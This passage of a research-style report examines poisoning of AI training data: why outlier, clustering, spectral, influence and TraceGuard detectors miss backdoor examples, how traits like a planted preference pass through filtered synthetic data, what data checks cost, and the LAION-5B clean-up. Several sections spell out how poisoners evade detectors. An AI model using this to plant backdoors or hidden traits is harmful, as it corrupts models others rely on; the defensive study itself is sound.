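The important condition is that synthetic data *replaces* the original. Also in 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked what happens if developers keep the old data and add to it. A simple example shows why this makes such a difference. Someone estimates the average height in a country from n measurements, generates n synthetic heights around that estimate, estimates the average again, and so on. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of random error, and after 10 rounds the variance of the estimate is 10 times what it was after the first. If all the batches stay in the dataset, the new batch in round i is only one of i, so its error counts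 for 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much variance. The total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ...

times the original variance. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) cites later work on how general this limit is.

The web resembles the second case more than the first, because old crawls still exist and people continue to write. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much harm a growing synthetic share does when the original data stays. *ForTIFAI* (2025) lowers the share of real data from 100% to about 15% over six stages and measures how long a model's performance stays above a threshold. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that training stays stable only if the share of real data is high enough. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), a theorem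 by Dohmatob and colleagues shows that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A model whose progress halts stops benefiting from more data of the same mixture, but it doesn't get worse with each generation. *Context Collapse* itself concludes that carefully accumulating data can prevent the catastrophic outcome. In the theorems, synthetic data is also generally an unselected sample of a model's output, but developers who generate data on purpose can check it and discard the bad part. Total collapse therefore looks unlikely for developers who keep their old data. A slower loss of rare material, such as small languages and obscure subjects, is harder to rule out because it would barely change average scores.

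### Machine-made is not the same as false

Machine-made text is not necessarily false or hostile. A model's translation of a safety leaflet may be accurate, and a scientist who isn't a native speaker may use a chatbot only to correct grammar. The journalist's page about hot dogs was a deliberate lie of a kind people have always been able to write without help. A filter that removed all machine-made text would delete the translated leaflet but leave the journalist's page in the data.

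Text written by a person can still be unsafe to train on, since one person can write 250 poisoned documents by hand in a few weeks. Machine-made text has its own risk, because a model can pass on hidden traits through text that looks harmless. That risk depends on which model wrote the text and why, and an auditor can't learn either from a detector that only classifies text as human or machine-made.

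### Cover for poisoned examples

The mixture of human-made and machine-made documents still makes a poisoner's work easier. Suppose that 250 of a million documents are poisoned and that a model wrote all 250. When only 1% of documents were machine-made, a perfect detector of machine-made text would have narrowed the search to 10,000 documents, of which one in 40 would have been poisoned. At 24%, it narrows the search only to 240,000, of which about one in 960 is poisoned. The detector is just as accurate as before, but a flag is now only weak evidence that a document is poisoned.

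Style has become a less useful clue for the same reason. Stiff, over-regular prose might once have made a reader suspect a spam operation, but it now appears on the pages of dog-walking services and roofing contractors. Pew found that em dashes are about twice as frequent on web pages as in 2023, and that the pattern "it's not just X, it's Y" has nearly tripled. Xu and Malkin cite evidence that people have begun to use words that chatbots favour. A poisoner who writes with a popular chatbot therefore produces text in the same style as millions of harmless pages.

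Similar answers have also become weaker evidence of coordination. If 50 accounts submit almost the same answer, one person may be running them all. But Xu and Malkin found that suspected chatbot answers resemble one another more than human answers do, so 50 unconnected workers who consult the same chatbot can produce the same pattern. Respondents in Velutharambath and colleagues' study already treat high similarity between workers as a sign of chatbot use. An auditor who does the same could mistake a coordinated attack for lazy workers using a chatbot.

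The record of where a text came from tends to disappear as people handle it. A worker who pastes in a chatbot's answer submits it under their own name. Khosravani and Mockus describe projects that combine a coding agent's changes into a single commit, which erases the agent's name from the history. When a developer has a model rephrase a page, the wording no longer points to the original author. Unless somebody signed a record of the text's origin when it was made, an auditor can't recover that origin from the text.

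## Why screening misses altered examples

An auditor who can't find out where a document came from has to look for signs of poisoning in the document itself. Ordinary quality filters don't do this, which is why they kept most of Poison Fountain's faulty code. Researchers have built detectors for the purpose. They score them by recall, the share of poisoned examples that a detector catches, and by false positive rate, the share of clean examples that it wrongly flags. Some also report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned:

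F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If either precision or recall is close to zero, so is F1.

### Odd text and unusually fluent text

An outlier filter scores each example by how unusual it is and discards those with the highest scores. For text, the usual score is perplexity, which is high for gibberish, so crude backdoors with a trigger of random characters are easy to catch. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) caught every example with the nonsense trigger in a public backdoor dataset, and flagged no clean ones, just by comparing the dataset's word frequencies with those in ordinary data.

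Poisoned text can be less unusual than clean text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* measured the perplexity of inputs for three fine-tuning tasks. In a collection of tweets, the median perplexity was 233 for clean inputs and 59 for poisoned ones. A filter that flagged inputs with high perplexity, using a cutoff that wrongly flagged less than 5% of clean inputs, caught 2.8% of the poisoned ones in one task and none in the other two. A second filter, which flagged examples on which a partly trained model still had a high loss, did even worse because the model had learned the poisoned examples first. In two of the tasks, almost every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one.

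A developer could instead flag unusually fluent text, which would have worked fairly well on this data. But the developer doesn't know in advance whether the poison will have unusually high or low fluency, and checking for both flags more clean text. Some poison may have neither, such as the plain prose that planted the agent backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*.

### A hundred poisoned examples among 5,040

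Furukawa and Oprea tested more elaborate filters on a fine-tuning set of mathematics problems like those users contribute. The poisoner wants the finished model to leak other contributors' questions. Each poisoned example is a request for a question on some topic, answered with an ordinary mathematics question. With fifty of these in the set, one model reproduced 8.8% of other contributors' questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%.

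The filtering test mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones and set three anomaly detectors to flag the most unusual 2%. This favoured the detectors, since 2% was about the true share of poisoned examples, which a real developer wouldn't know. The best detector, CVDD, learns what normal text in the collection looks like. It reached a precision of 0.369 and a recall of 0.388, for an F1 of 0.378. About 38 of the roughly 100 examples it flagged were poisoned, and it missed about 60 others. It did this well only when it saw the answers alone, and it caught no poisoned examples when it saw the requests alone. Five of the nine combinations of detector and input caught none.

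A language model also judged whether each example was relevant, safe and respectful of privacy, and it caught 4% of the altered ones. A mathematics question that follows a request for one is fine by itself, but repeating the pairing causes harm, and a judge that reads one example at a time can't detect the repetition. The requests all followed one template, so a developer who counted repeated openings would probably have found them.

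### Groups in a model's internal activity

Other detectors examine how a model processes the examples. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) relies on the idea that a poisoned model can give the same answer for different reasons. For instance, it classifies one picture as a ship because of the hull, and a picture of a truck as a ship because of the trigger. The developer trains a model on the untrusted data, runs every example through it again and records the activity of the last hidden layer. For each label, the method compresses these records to a few dimensions and splits them into two groups with k-means, a standard procedure that assigns each record to the nearer of two centres. If some of the examples with that label are poisoned, they should end up together in one group.

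However, k-means returns two groups whether or not the data are poisoned, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. For example, clean pictures of ships might split into ships at sea and ships in harbour. The developer therefore has to decide whether the groups are far enough apart to suggest poisoning. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested the usual measure of separation and found that many clean sets scored as more suspicious than sets containing backdoor examples.

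Poisoned and clean examples may also overlap. According to the overview, poisoned and clean images are poorly separated when the trigger is a single changed pixel. A poisoner can also reduce the separation on purpose. Earlier attacks of this sort required control of the training process, but *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) showed that they can work with altered training examples alone, which are all a member of the public can supply.

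### The direction of greatest spread

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) use the same internal records without sorting them into groups. For each label, they subtract the average record and find the direction in which the records vary most. They score each example by the square of its distance from the average along that direction, remove the highest-scoring examples and retrain the network. In their test on small images, 250 poisoned images, equal to 5% of the clean images with the chosen label, made a network misclassify over 90% of images containing the trigger. After removal and retraining, the misclassification rate was often within one percentage point of a clean network's.

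The method depends heavily on the poisoned share of the data. Let ε be that share, D the distance between the average clean record and the average poisoned one, and σ² the ordinary variance of the records. When ε is small, the variance along the line between the two averages is about

σ² + ε × D²

This detector reveals the poison only if the poisoned examples are numerous enough, and far enough from the clean ones, to make the line between the two groups the direction of greatest spread. Tran and colleagues prove that D² ≥ 6σ²/ε is sufficient, where D is the distance between the groups' averages, σ is the maximum spread within each group, and ε is the poisoned share of the data. D would have to be about 11 times σ at a share of 5%, and about 4,900 times σ for 250 documents in a billion, though a smaller distance may be enough. A simple backdoor seems to need a roughly fixed number of poisoned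 documents, while the detector depends on their share of the dataset. A larger dataset therefore hides the poison better without weakening the backdoor much. Sorting the data by label raises the poisoned share within one label, but pretraining text has no labels.

Even when a large share of the examples is poisoned, detection isn't guaranteed. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tried the method on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, with correct labels and no visible trigger. The experimenters told the detector which class to search and let it flag 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned ones. Later work has also mostly tested large shares. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of code, describes a poisoning rate of 1% as low.

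### From a bad answer back to the data

Suppose a user reports that a chatbot gave a dangerous answer. An influence function estimates which training examples made that answer more likely, without retraining the model. Let m be the logarithm of the answer's probability. Giving a training example z slightly more weight shifts the parameters, and the shift changes m at a rate of

influence of z ≈ −∇m · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

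Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the example's loss and ∇m is the gradient of m. H is a table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradients change with the parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has 49 billion billion entries, so in practice people approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the technique from models with at most 300 million parameters to language models with up to 52 billion.

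Influence estimates are not very reliable. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) checked three approximations by retraining small language models on controlled selections of data. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always have the property in question. An auditor who deleted them might therefore remove related documents and leave some of the ones responsible.

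*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test of methods that trace a model's bad answer back to the training examples behind it. In a set of 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of them poisoned, a method that uses the model's internal representations identified the poisoned examples almost perfectly, while methods based on parameter gradients did poorly. But the experimenters already had a prompt that set off the backdoor. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has no bad answer to trace, and Tran and colleagues make the same objection to using influence functions against backdoors. Tracing is therefore more useful after an incident than for screening data beforehand.

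### TraceGuard and its limits

Poisoners can adapt to any of these tests. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for a trait that they can't easily remove from their poisoned examples. To teach a model a false association, the examples have to push it in the same direction, so they should have something in common.

TraceGuard screens pairs of images and texts. For each pair, it finds the ten most similar images in the dataset and checks whether their texts are similar too. It then does the same starting from the text. It also checks how often short phrases recur, and whether removing a phrase makes the text fit its neighbours better. It ranks the pairs by six measures of this kind, looks for pairs near the top of several rankings, and uses shared phrases or sudden drops in the scores to decide where to stop. The developer doesn't have to train a model first or guess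 how much of the data is poisoned.

Across 19 attack settings, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best competing method removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. In 13 of the 19 settings, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time on models trained on the data TraceGuard kept.

High recall did not always stop the attack, because the few poisoned examples that TraceGuard missed could be enough for it to succeed. In one setting, TraceGuard caught 91% of the poisoned examples, but the attack's success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate run with the same attack, removing only the poisoned examples that TraceGuard had caught left a success rate of 79%, while removing every poisoned example left 1.6%.

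Li and colleagues also report stress tests in which TraceGuard caught no examples of an attack called BadCLIP++ at any of the four poisoning rates they tried below 5%, though it removed 10% of the data each time. The low rates can't fully explain this, because TraceGuard had caught every BadCLIP++ example in the main comparison, where the removal figures imply that only about 0.3% of the data was poisoned. The rest of the dataset seems to matter, since TraceGuard caught all the BadCLIP++ examples when one other attack was present and almost none when three were. Replacing the model that turns images and texts into vectors with a closely related one could also cut the share of BadCLIP++ examples caught from 100% to 1%.

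The detector also flagged clean data. It removed 5% to 10% of the data in clean datasets from a single source, and 20% of the data in a clean mixture of sources. It removed 41% of the data from one source in that mixture.

Finally, they tested TraceGuard against attackers who knew how it worked. Some disguised both images and text and escaped detection, but their attack's effect fell from 87% to 8% before any filtering, as expected from the reasoning behind TraceGuard. But in another attack, varying only the text cut TraceGuard's recall from 100% to 13%. After filtering, this version worked 16% of the time, compared with 2% for the original.

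### A million false alarms

Nearly all these tests used much more poison than a stranger could put into a web-scale dataset. Suppose 250 of a billion documents are poisoned, and a developer's detector has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of only 0.1%. It would catch about 248 of the poisoned documents but also flag about a million clean ones. Only about one flagged document in 4,000 would be poisoned, and there would be too many for anyone to check by reading them.

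But the developer can discard everything the detector flags without working out which documents are poisoned. This removes 0.1% of the corpus and leaves two or three poisoned documents. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, even 100 were too few to plant a backdoor. Recall therefore matters much more than precision for a developer with data to spare. The loss may matter more if the false alarms fall mainly on one small language or specialised subject.

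A poisoner can respond by submitting more. If a filter removes a share p of the poisoned documents, and k of them have to survive, the poisoner must submit

k / (1 − p)

With p = 0.99, getting 250 through requires 25,000. The same calculation shows how little most of the detectors above would slow a poisoner down:

| Detector | Recall | Clean data flagged | Submissions for 250 to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
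| Imagined detector | 99% | 0.1% | 25,000 |
| TraceGuard, average of 19 settings | 98.4% | 5.4% | about 15,600 |
| CVDD on answers | 38.8% | about 1.3% | about 410 |
| Perplexity, best of three tasks | 2.8% | under 5% | about 257 |

How hard it is to plant 25,000 poisoned examples depends on how the poisoner gets text into the data. Someone with a website can generate that many pages in an afternoon, but a developer can limit how many pages it takes from one site. Comments on other people's sites are spread out but take much more work. By Graf and colleagues' estimates, the poisoner would need about 630,000 pages with comment sections instead of 6,300, and moderators on some of them would notice the campaign. A fine-tuning dataset of 10,000 examples can't contain 25,000 poisoned ones at all.

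In a dataset of a billion documents, 25,000 poisoned ones make up only 0.0025%. The spectral signatures formula puts the distance that guarantees detection at 490 times σ, down from 4,900 but still very large. A site owner who sees the same claim 50 times is more likely to catch the poisoner than a statistical test on the finished dataset is.

The calculation also assumes that each document has an independent 1% chance of getting through, but real detectors tend to miss certain kinds of examples and catch others. Sending more poisoned documents achieves nothing if they all have a feature that the detector recognises, while 250 may be enough if the poisoner finds a kind that it misses. A poisoner who can run the detector can look for that kind before publishing anything, so the factor of 100 applies only to those who can't. This is a reason for developers to keep their filters private.

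### A hat as a trigger

Each of these detectors depends on an assumption about what poison looks like. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that some such assumption is unavoidable. They pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on the altered collection tended to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else.

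The collection could contain exactly the same files if nobody had tampered with it and cat owners simply liked to photograph their pets in hats. A detector would have to give the same result in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them. Such features do occur naturally. In the original ImageNet, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier label it "tennis ball", and in another collection, adding antlers can make a classifier label a picture "deer".

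Khaddaj and colleagues list the assumptions behind existing defences. Clustering and spectral methods assume that poisoned and clean examples are separable in the model's internal representations. Some defences assume that the trigger is small, which isn't true of a hat. Others assume that poison makes the model worse on clean data, which correctly labelled poison may not do. Still others assume that every feature the model needs appears in more examples than a poisoner could supply, which is false for rare but useful features.

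Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with some feature when k training examples have it. The feature's strength is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example changes the result. If some natural feature were stronger than the planted trigger, they argue, it would itself make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to prefer removing the planted one. To illustrate the measure, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a small image collection, though the detector itself uses a cheaper approximation. The assumption has a cost that their own example suggests. A few pictures of a rare dog breed also improve the model's answers quickly, so a filter for strong features could remove what the model needs to recognise that breed.

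Detection can still be useful despite this result. A string of random characters that always precedes gibberish is very unlikely to have arisen naturally, and a developer loses nothing by assuming someone planted it. A developer may also want to remove the hat shortcut regardless of who caused it, because a classifier that mistakes hats for cats is faulty. The result matters most when the trigger is something ordinary, such as a company's name, and there are good reasons for the model to treat it differently from other words.

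### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the examples so far, the poisoned data contain the association that the model learns. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an apparent exception, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. The experimenters tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators. Then they fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists and ask for its favourite animal. In some cases, the student answers "cat" much more often than before.

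Telling the teacher to love cats slightly changes which numbers it picks. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work showing that most of the effect comes from the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. The student picks up the preference as it learns to imitate those choices, but a person who reads the lists sees only numbers.

At first the effect seemed to require a teacher and student from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must start from the same parameters, because otherwise nothing would link those particular numbers to cats in the student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences between the Qwen and OLMo model families, in both directions, and found no transfer.

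Nief and colleagues found further conditions for subliminal learning. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small addition to the model instead of all its parameters. A preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with a medium-sized addition, but to only 10.3% with a very large one, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also largely disappeared when the test omitted the standard opening instruction used in training, with the preference reaching only 12.9% for the same medium-sized addition. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of the training method.

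Later results weaken these conditions. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer between small models that differed in their starting parameters, training data, size or architecture, and also found it when all of a model's parameters were trained. But the effect was much weaker between different models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of runs beat every comparison run without the trait, typically by 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, 14% did, typically by 2.5 points. The earlier test with Qwen could easily have missed an effect that small and irregular. A shared origin therefore seems necessary only for strong transfer through numbers.

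Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. The Pythia result suggests that an auditor could sometimes detect it by comparing how often each number appears with clean output from the same teacher.

Ordinary text carries traits between model families more easily. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues told a teacher model to love a target such as Ronald Reagan and to answer everyday requests briefly. They removed every answer in which a keyword search or a language model found a hint of Reagan. Student models from several other families trained on the remaining answers and still picked up the preference. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, named Reagan in 80% of relevant answers after training on a random 90% of the data, in 64% after a judge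 that knew exactly how the attack worked had filtered the data, and in 60% after another model had paraphrased every answer. Across four such targets, no word count or judge flagged more than 6% of the examples. Activation clustering and spectral signatures did not stop the attack either.

Filtering could hardly have worked, because every example in these datasets came from the biased teacher, and removing 6% of them left a dataset that was still entirely poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the effect depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, whereas in Souly and colleagues' experiments it depended on the number. Draganov and colleagues' version with a trigger used a dataset that was half poisoned. Someone who can plant only a few hundred web pages could not poison a large enough share of a large model's training data, but a supplier of synthetic data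 could, and might do so by accident if the model that wrote the data had a bias nobody knew about.

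## What checking training data costs

The simplest check is to have people read the data. The FineWeb dataset contains 15 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading it once takes

15 trillion × 0.75 / 250 = 45 billion minutes = 750 million hours

or 375,000 working years of 2,000 hours. At $10 an hour, the wage that *LINEAGE* (2026) assumes for people who label scientific papers, the bill is $7.5 billion.

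Someone who reads at that speed will notice spam but has no time to check anything. *LINEAGE* allows 20 to 60 seconds to decide what type of paper something is, and 3 to 10 minutes to work out how it builds on earlier papers. Doing both for about 120,000 papers would cost between $63,000 and $209,000 by hand, and less than $700 by machine. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), which is about labelling opinions in news articles, assumes 2.5 minutes to read an article, one minute to label it, and two minutes of an expert's time for every tenth label. With annotators at €25 an hour and experts at €100, an article with one label costs about €1.79, so a billion would cost about €1.8 billion. None of these estimates includes checking whether the text is true.

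### Reading a random sample

Sampling works well for common faults. If 5% of a dataset is spam, a random sample of 10,000 documents will usually estimate that share to within 0.4 percentage points, whether the dataset has a million documents or a billion.

It works very badly for rare ones. If 250 of a billion documents are poisoned, the chance that a sample of 10,000 contains even one of them is

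1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.25%

An auditor who finds nothing wrong in n random documents can be 95% confident only that the true rate of poisoned documents is below about 3/n. After a clean sample of 10,000, a dataset of a billion documents could still contain about 300,000 poisoned ones, 1,200 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of 250 poisoned documents from that dataset, the auditor would have to sample 12 million. Reading them at 2.5 minutes each would take 250 years of work, and the auditor would still have to recognise the poisoned document.

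Sampling is more useful when something else narrows the search first. The imagined detector with 99% recall flags about a million documents, of which about one in 4,000 is poisoned. An auditor who reads a random 12,000 of them, which takes about 500 hours, has the same 95% chance of finding at least one that is poisoned. An auditor can also take a few pages from every website instead of sampling documents at random. This would expose a site that is fake throughout, but would probably miss a comment planted on a genuine site.

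### Having a model read everything

A language model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token it reads. A checker with n parameters therefore needs about 2nT operations to read T tokens. Training a model with N parameters on the same tokens takes about 6NT, because computing the gradient is about twice as much work as reading. Checking then costs this share of the training run:

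2nT / 6NT = n / (3N)

Checking training data with a 1-billion-parameter model adds a third of one percent to the compute needed to train a 100-billion-parameter model. If the checker is as large as the model being trained, it adds a third.

That figure assumes the checker reads each document once and writes no reasoning. Every token it writes takes another 2n operations. If it writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning about a 1,000-token document, it processes six times as much text, and a checker as large as the model then uses twice as much compute as the training.

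The formula also assumes that the developer keeps everything the checker reads. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that the DCLM-baseline pipeline keeps only 2.1% of the tokens in its raw pool. Running the 1-billion-parameter checker on the whole pool would take about 16% as much compute as training on what remains. This is a good reason to filter first with rules that need little compute, then run the model only on what they leave.

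Small checkers also save less time than their size suggests. Essential AI replaced a 32-billion-parameter model with a 0.5-billion-parameter one to label its web dataset, *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025). When both models wrote answers of the same length, the small one was only 3.6 times as fast. Cutting its average answer from 791 tokens to 51 made it another ten times faster.

### Published bills

Several developers have reported what it took to label or score a real corpus. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a classifier that scored pages for educational value, and *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) describes three models that labelled medical web pages. In *propella-1* (2026), Idahl, Droste and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model to label documents for 18 properties, such as commercial bias and depth of reasoning.

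| Source | Amount of data | GPU-hours | GPU-hours per million documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The FineWeb Datasets* | 15 trillion tokens | 6,000 (H100) | about 0.4 |
| *Essential-Web v1.0* | 23.6 billion documents | 90,000 (MI300X) | 3.8 |
| *Where Does the Signal Live?* | 18.9 million documents | 87 (H100) | 4.6 |
| Idahl and colleagues | 500 million documents | 13,800 (A100) | 28 |

The processors differ in speed, so the rows are only roughly comparable. On an H100, Idahl and colleagues' model needs 10.3 hours per million documents. (The first row assumes about 1,000 tokens per document, the average in *Essential-Web v1.0*.)

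For comparison, the 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) took 15,632 H100-hours to train on 550 billion tokens. If training time grows in proportion to parameters and tokens, training on 15 trillion tokens would take about 500,000 hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and about 6.2 million for one with 100 billion. Labelling those 15 trillion tokens with Idahl and colleagues' model would take about 154,000 hours, or 31% of the smaller run and 2.5% of the larger one. Both percentages are nearly twice what the formula predicts, presumably in part because the labelling model also has to read its instructions and write out 18 labels.

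The *Deep Ignorance* experiment is also the closest of these to a safety check, since it removed text about dangerous biology. It flagged documents using a list of 6,178 technical terms, then ran a small classifier on only those documents. Filtering took 0.83% as much compute as the training run. Running the classifier accounted for less than a third of that, and most of the rest went to preparing the filter. A developer trying to remove poison can't copy this design directly, because it requires knowing the subject in advance.

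### Paying more to check facts

None of the labels in the table establishes that a document is true. *Essential-Web v1.0* does include a label for technical correctness, and it tested three large models on that label. On random documents, the three models agreed with two reference models at a kappa of only 0.52 to 0.60, compared with an average of 0.70 to 0.80 over all twelve labels. The reference models were also language models, and models agreed poorly with people about the defects in Poison Fountain's documents.

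A checker could look up each claim instead. If each document contains ten claims that need checking, 15 billion documents require 150 billion searches. Assuming each search costs a tenth of a cent, the searches alone would cost $150 million.

It isn't clear how much this would improve accuracy. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) tested automatic fact-checking of long medical answers. Replacing a fixed medical collection with live Google searches did not improve recall or F1, and even a university hospital's website contained false statements. Using a stronger model didn't reliably help either. The smallest model tested, Mistral Small 3, had the highest recall, well ahead of GPT-5.4. High recall may come with many false alarms, so Mistral Small 3 isn't necessarily the best checker, but a developer can't assume that a bigger budget will make the checks accurate.

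### Tracing origin and licences

An auditor who can't verify each claim may settle for knowing where the data came from, but even this is a lot of work. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) brought together lawyers and machine-learning researchers to trace more than 1,800 text datasets. They found that popular hosting sites omitted licence information more than 70% of the time, and that error rates exceeded 50%. The audit treated each dataset as one item, however many authors had contributed to it.

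Careful records have the same limit. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) lists a source and a licence for the parts of an open model's corpus. The entry for FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, gives one web address and one licence for 1.3 trillion tokens. The licence covers the collection as a database but doesn't settle the rights in each page, and the entry doesn't identify who wrote the pages.

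Spending more on checks can't recover the origin of data if nobody recorded it. According to NewsX's *How Did Amazon Detect So Much Child Sexual Abuse Material*, which relays a Bloomberg report, Amazon scanned its training data in 2025 and reported hundreds of thousands of items that resembled known abuse images. It deliberately reported too many rather than too few. Nearly all the items came from outside sources such as the public web, but Amazon gave so little information about their origin that the US clearing house for such reports often could not act on them. Amazon could delete the files without that information, but investigators needed it to find who had posted them.

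### Good data thrown away

Filtering also deprives the model of whatever it would have learned from the discarded documents. Idahl and colleagues cite a finding that standard rule-based filters remove 18% of high-quality tokens. The loss can be small when the target is narrow. In *Deep Ignorance*, the strictest filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, though only about half of what its word list flagged in tests was unwanted material. The model's average score on general benchmarks fell by about half a percentage point.

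Discarded data becomes more valuable as computing power grows, because developers run out of good text and have to repeat it. A developer with only enough computing power to train on part of the web should pick the best part. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that the best filter kept the top 3% of documents at small computing budgets. For a budget of 10²³ operations, it predicts that the best filter keeps the top 10% of one collection and the top 30% of another.

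Mohri and colleagues compared a pool of 670 million tokens of raw web text with five filtered versions of it. When trained for long enough, models with at least 330 million parameters did better with the raw pool than with any filtered version. They estimate that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, using no filter could become the best choice once training uses around 10³⁰ operations. That is 1.4 million times the compute used to train Llama 3 8B, a Meta model from 2024, going by the figure in *It's All Training* (2026). The estimate is a very long extrapolation, and quality filters will presumably remain worthwhile for some time.

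Their experiments also suggest that developers needn't spend money removing scrambled text. They added web pages with the words in random order, in amounts up to eight times the original pool. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with these pages than without them, except at the largest amount, where training stopped too early to tell. The nonsense text that a tarpit generates is therefore unlikely to do much damage to a large model. Mohri and colleagues make an exception for false text that looks just like good text. They did not find much of it in Common Crawl, but a competent poisoner would write this kind of text, and it is the most expensive kind to detect.

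### Finding the fault after training

If a developer finds the poison only after training, the surest remedy is to remove it and train again. Let s be the cost of checking as a share of a training run, and suppose that checking lowers the chance of a forced restart from q₁ to q₂. Counting only computing costs, checking is worthwhile if

s < q₁ − q₂

To be worth running, the 1-billion-parameter checker from the earlier example only has to lower the chance of a restart by a third of a percentage point. A checker as large as the model has to lower it by 33 percentage points, which is hard to justify unless the developer expects trouble. This comparison leaves out the harm a poisoned model does before anyone notices, which would strengthen the case for checking, and ways to undo poison after training that take less compute than a restart, which would strengthen the case for waiting.

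Restarting training is affordable for a small model. The *Deep Ignorance* run took about five days on 128 processors, and a $476,000 computing contract covered all the project's pretraining runs. The 100-billion-parameter run estimated above would take about 400 times as long on the same machines.

### LAION-5B

The best-documented case of a problem found late in training data involved illegal images rather than poison. LAION-5B is a list of 5.8 billion links to captioned images, published by the nonprofit LAION. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset included child sexual abuse material. He had compared its images with fingerprints of known material, then used classifiers and searches for similar images to find more. TRT World's *AI image-generators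 conceal dangerous content of child exploitation* reports more than 3,200 suspected images, about 1,000 of them confirmed by outside organisations. LAION had filtered for such material before publishing the dataset but missed these images.

LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023, and released a cleaned version more than eight months later, on August 30, 2024. According to LAION (2024), two child-protection organisations supplied 16.2 million fingerprints of known images and links, and Thiel supplied about 3,000 more. The fingerprints matched 2,236 of the dataset's links, about one in 2.6 million, and many of those links were probably already dead.

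LAION could do this clean-up without opening any images because it already had hashes for the whole dataset. It had computed them in early 2023 to guard against a different problem, Carlini and colleagues' expired-domain poisoning attack.

The fingerprints covered only material that somebody had already found, so LAION also removed images if a classifier rated them very probably unsafe and their text contained suspicious keywords. This removed 65 million entries, about 29,000 for every known bad link. A stricter version of the dataset left out 176 million.

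Everybody who had copied the old list then had to clean their copy. Fortune (2023) reports that Thiel's group at Stanford asked them to delete any datasets derived from it or have an intermediary clean those datasets. After the new release, LAION advised them to compare their copy with the new list and delete any entries missing from the new one. Those entries include tens of millions of harmless ones, so the comparison doesn't reveal which links are illegal.

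There was no equivalent for trained models. Many people keep an old version of Stable Diffusion on their own computers, and Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said of that version, "We can't take that back."

Cleaning out poison would probably be harder. LAION worked from fingerprints that specialists had collected over many years, and nobody has such a collection for poisoned examples. Even if one existed, it might not help much against a service like Poison Fountain, because its documents are all different.

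### Who pays

Because n/(3N) shrinks as the trained model grows, checking costs the least relative to training for the laboratories with the largest models. They can also check a dataset once and train several models on it. For an open developer with an 8-billion-parameter model, the same labelling job could cost almost a third as much as the training.

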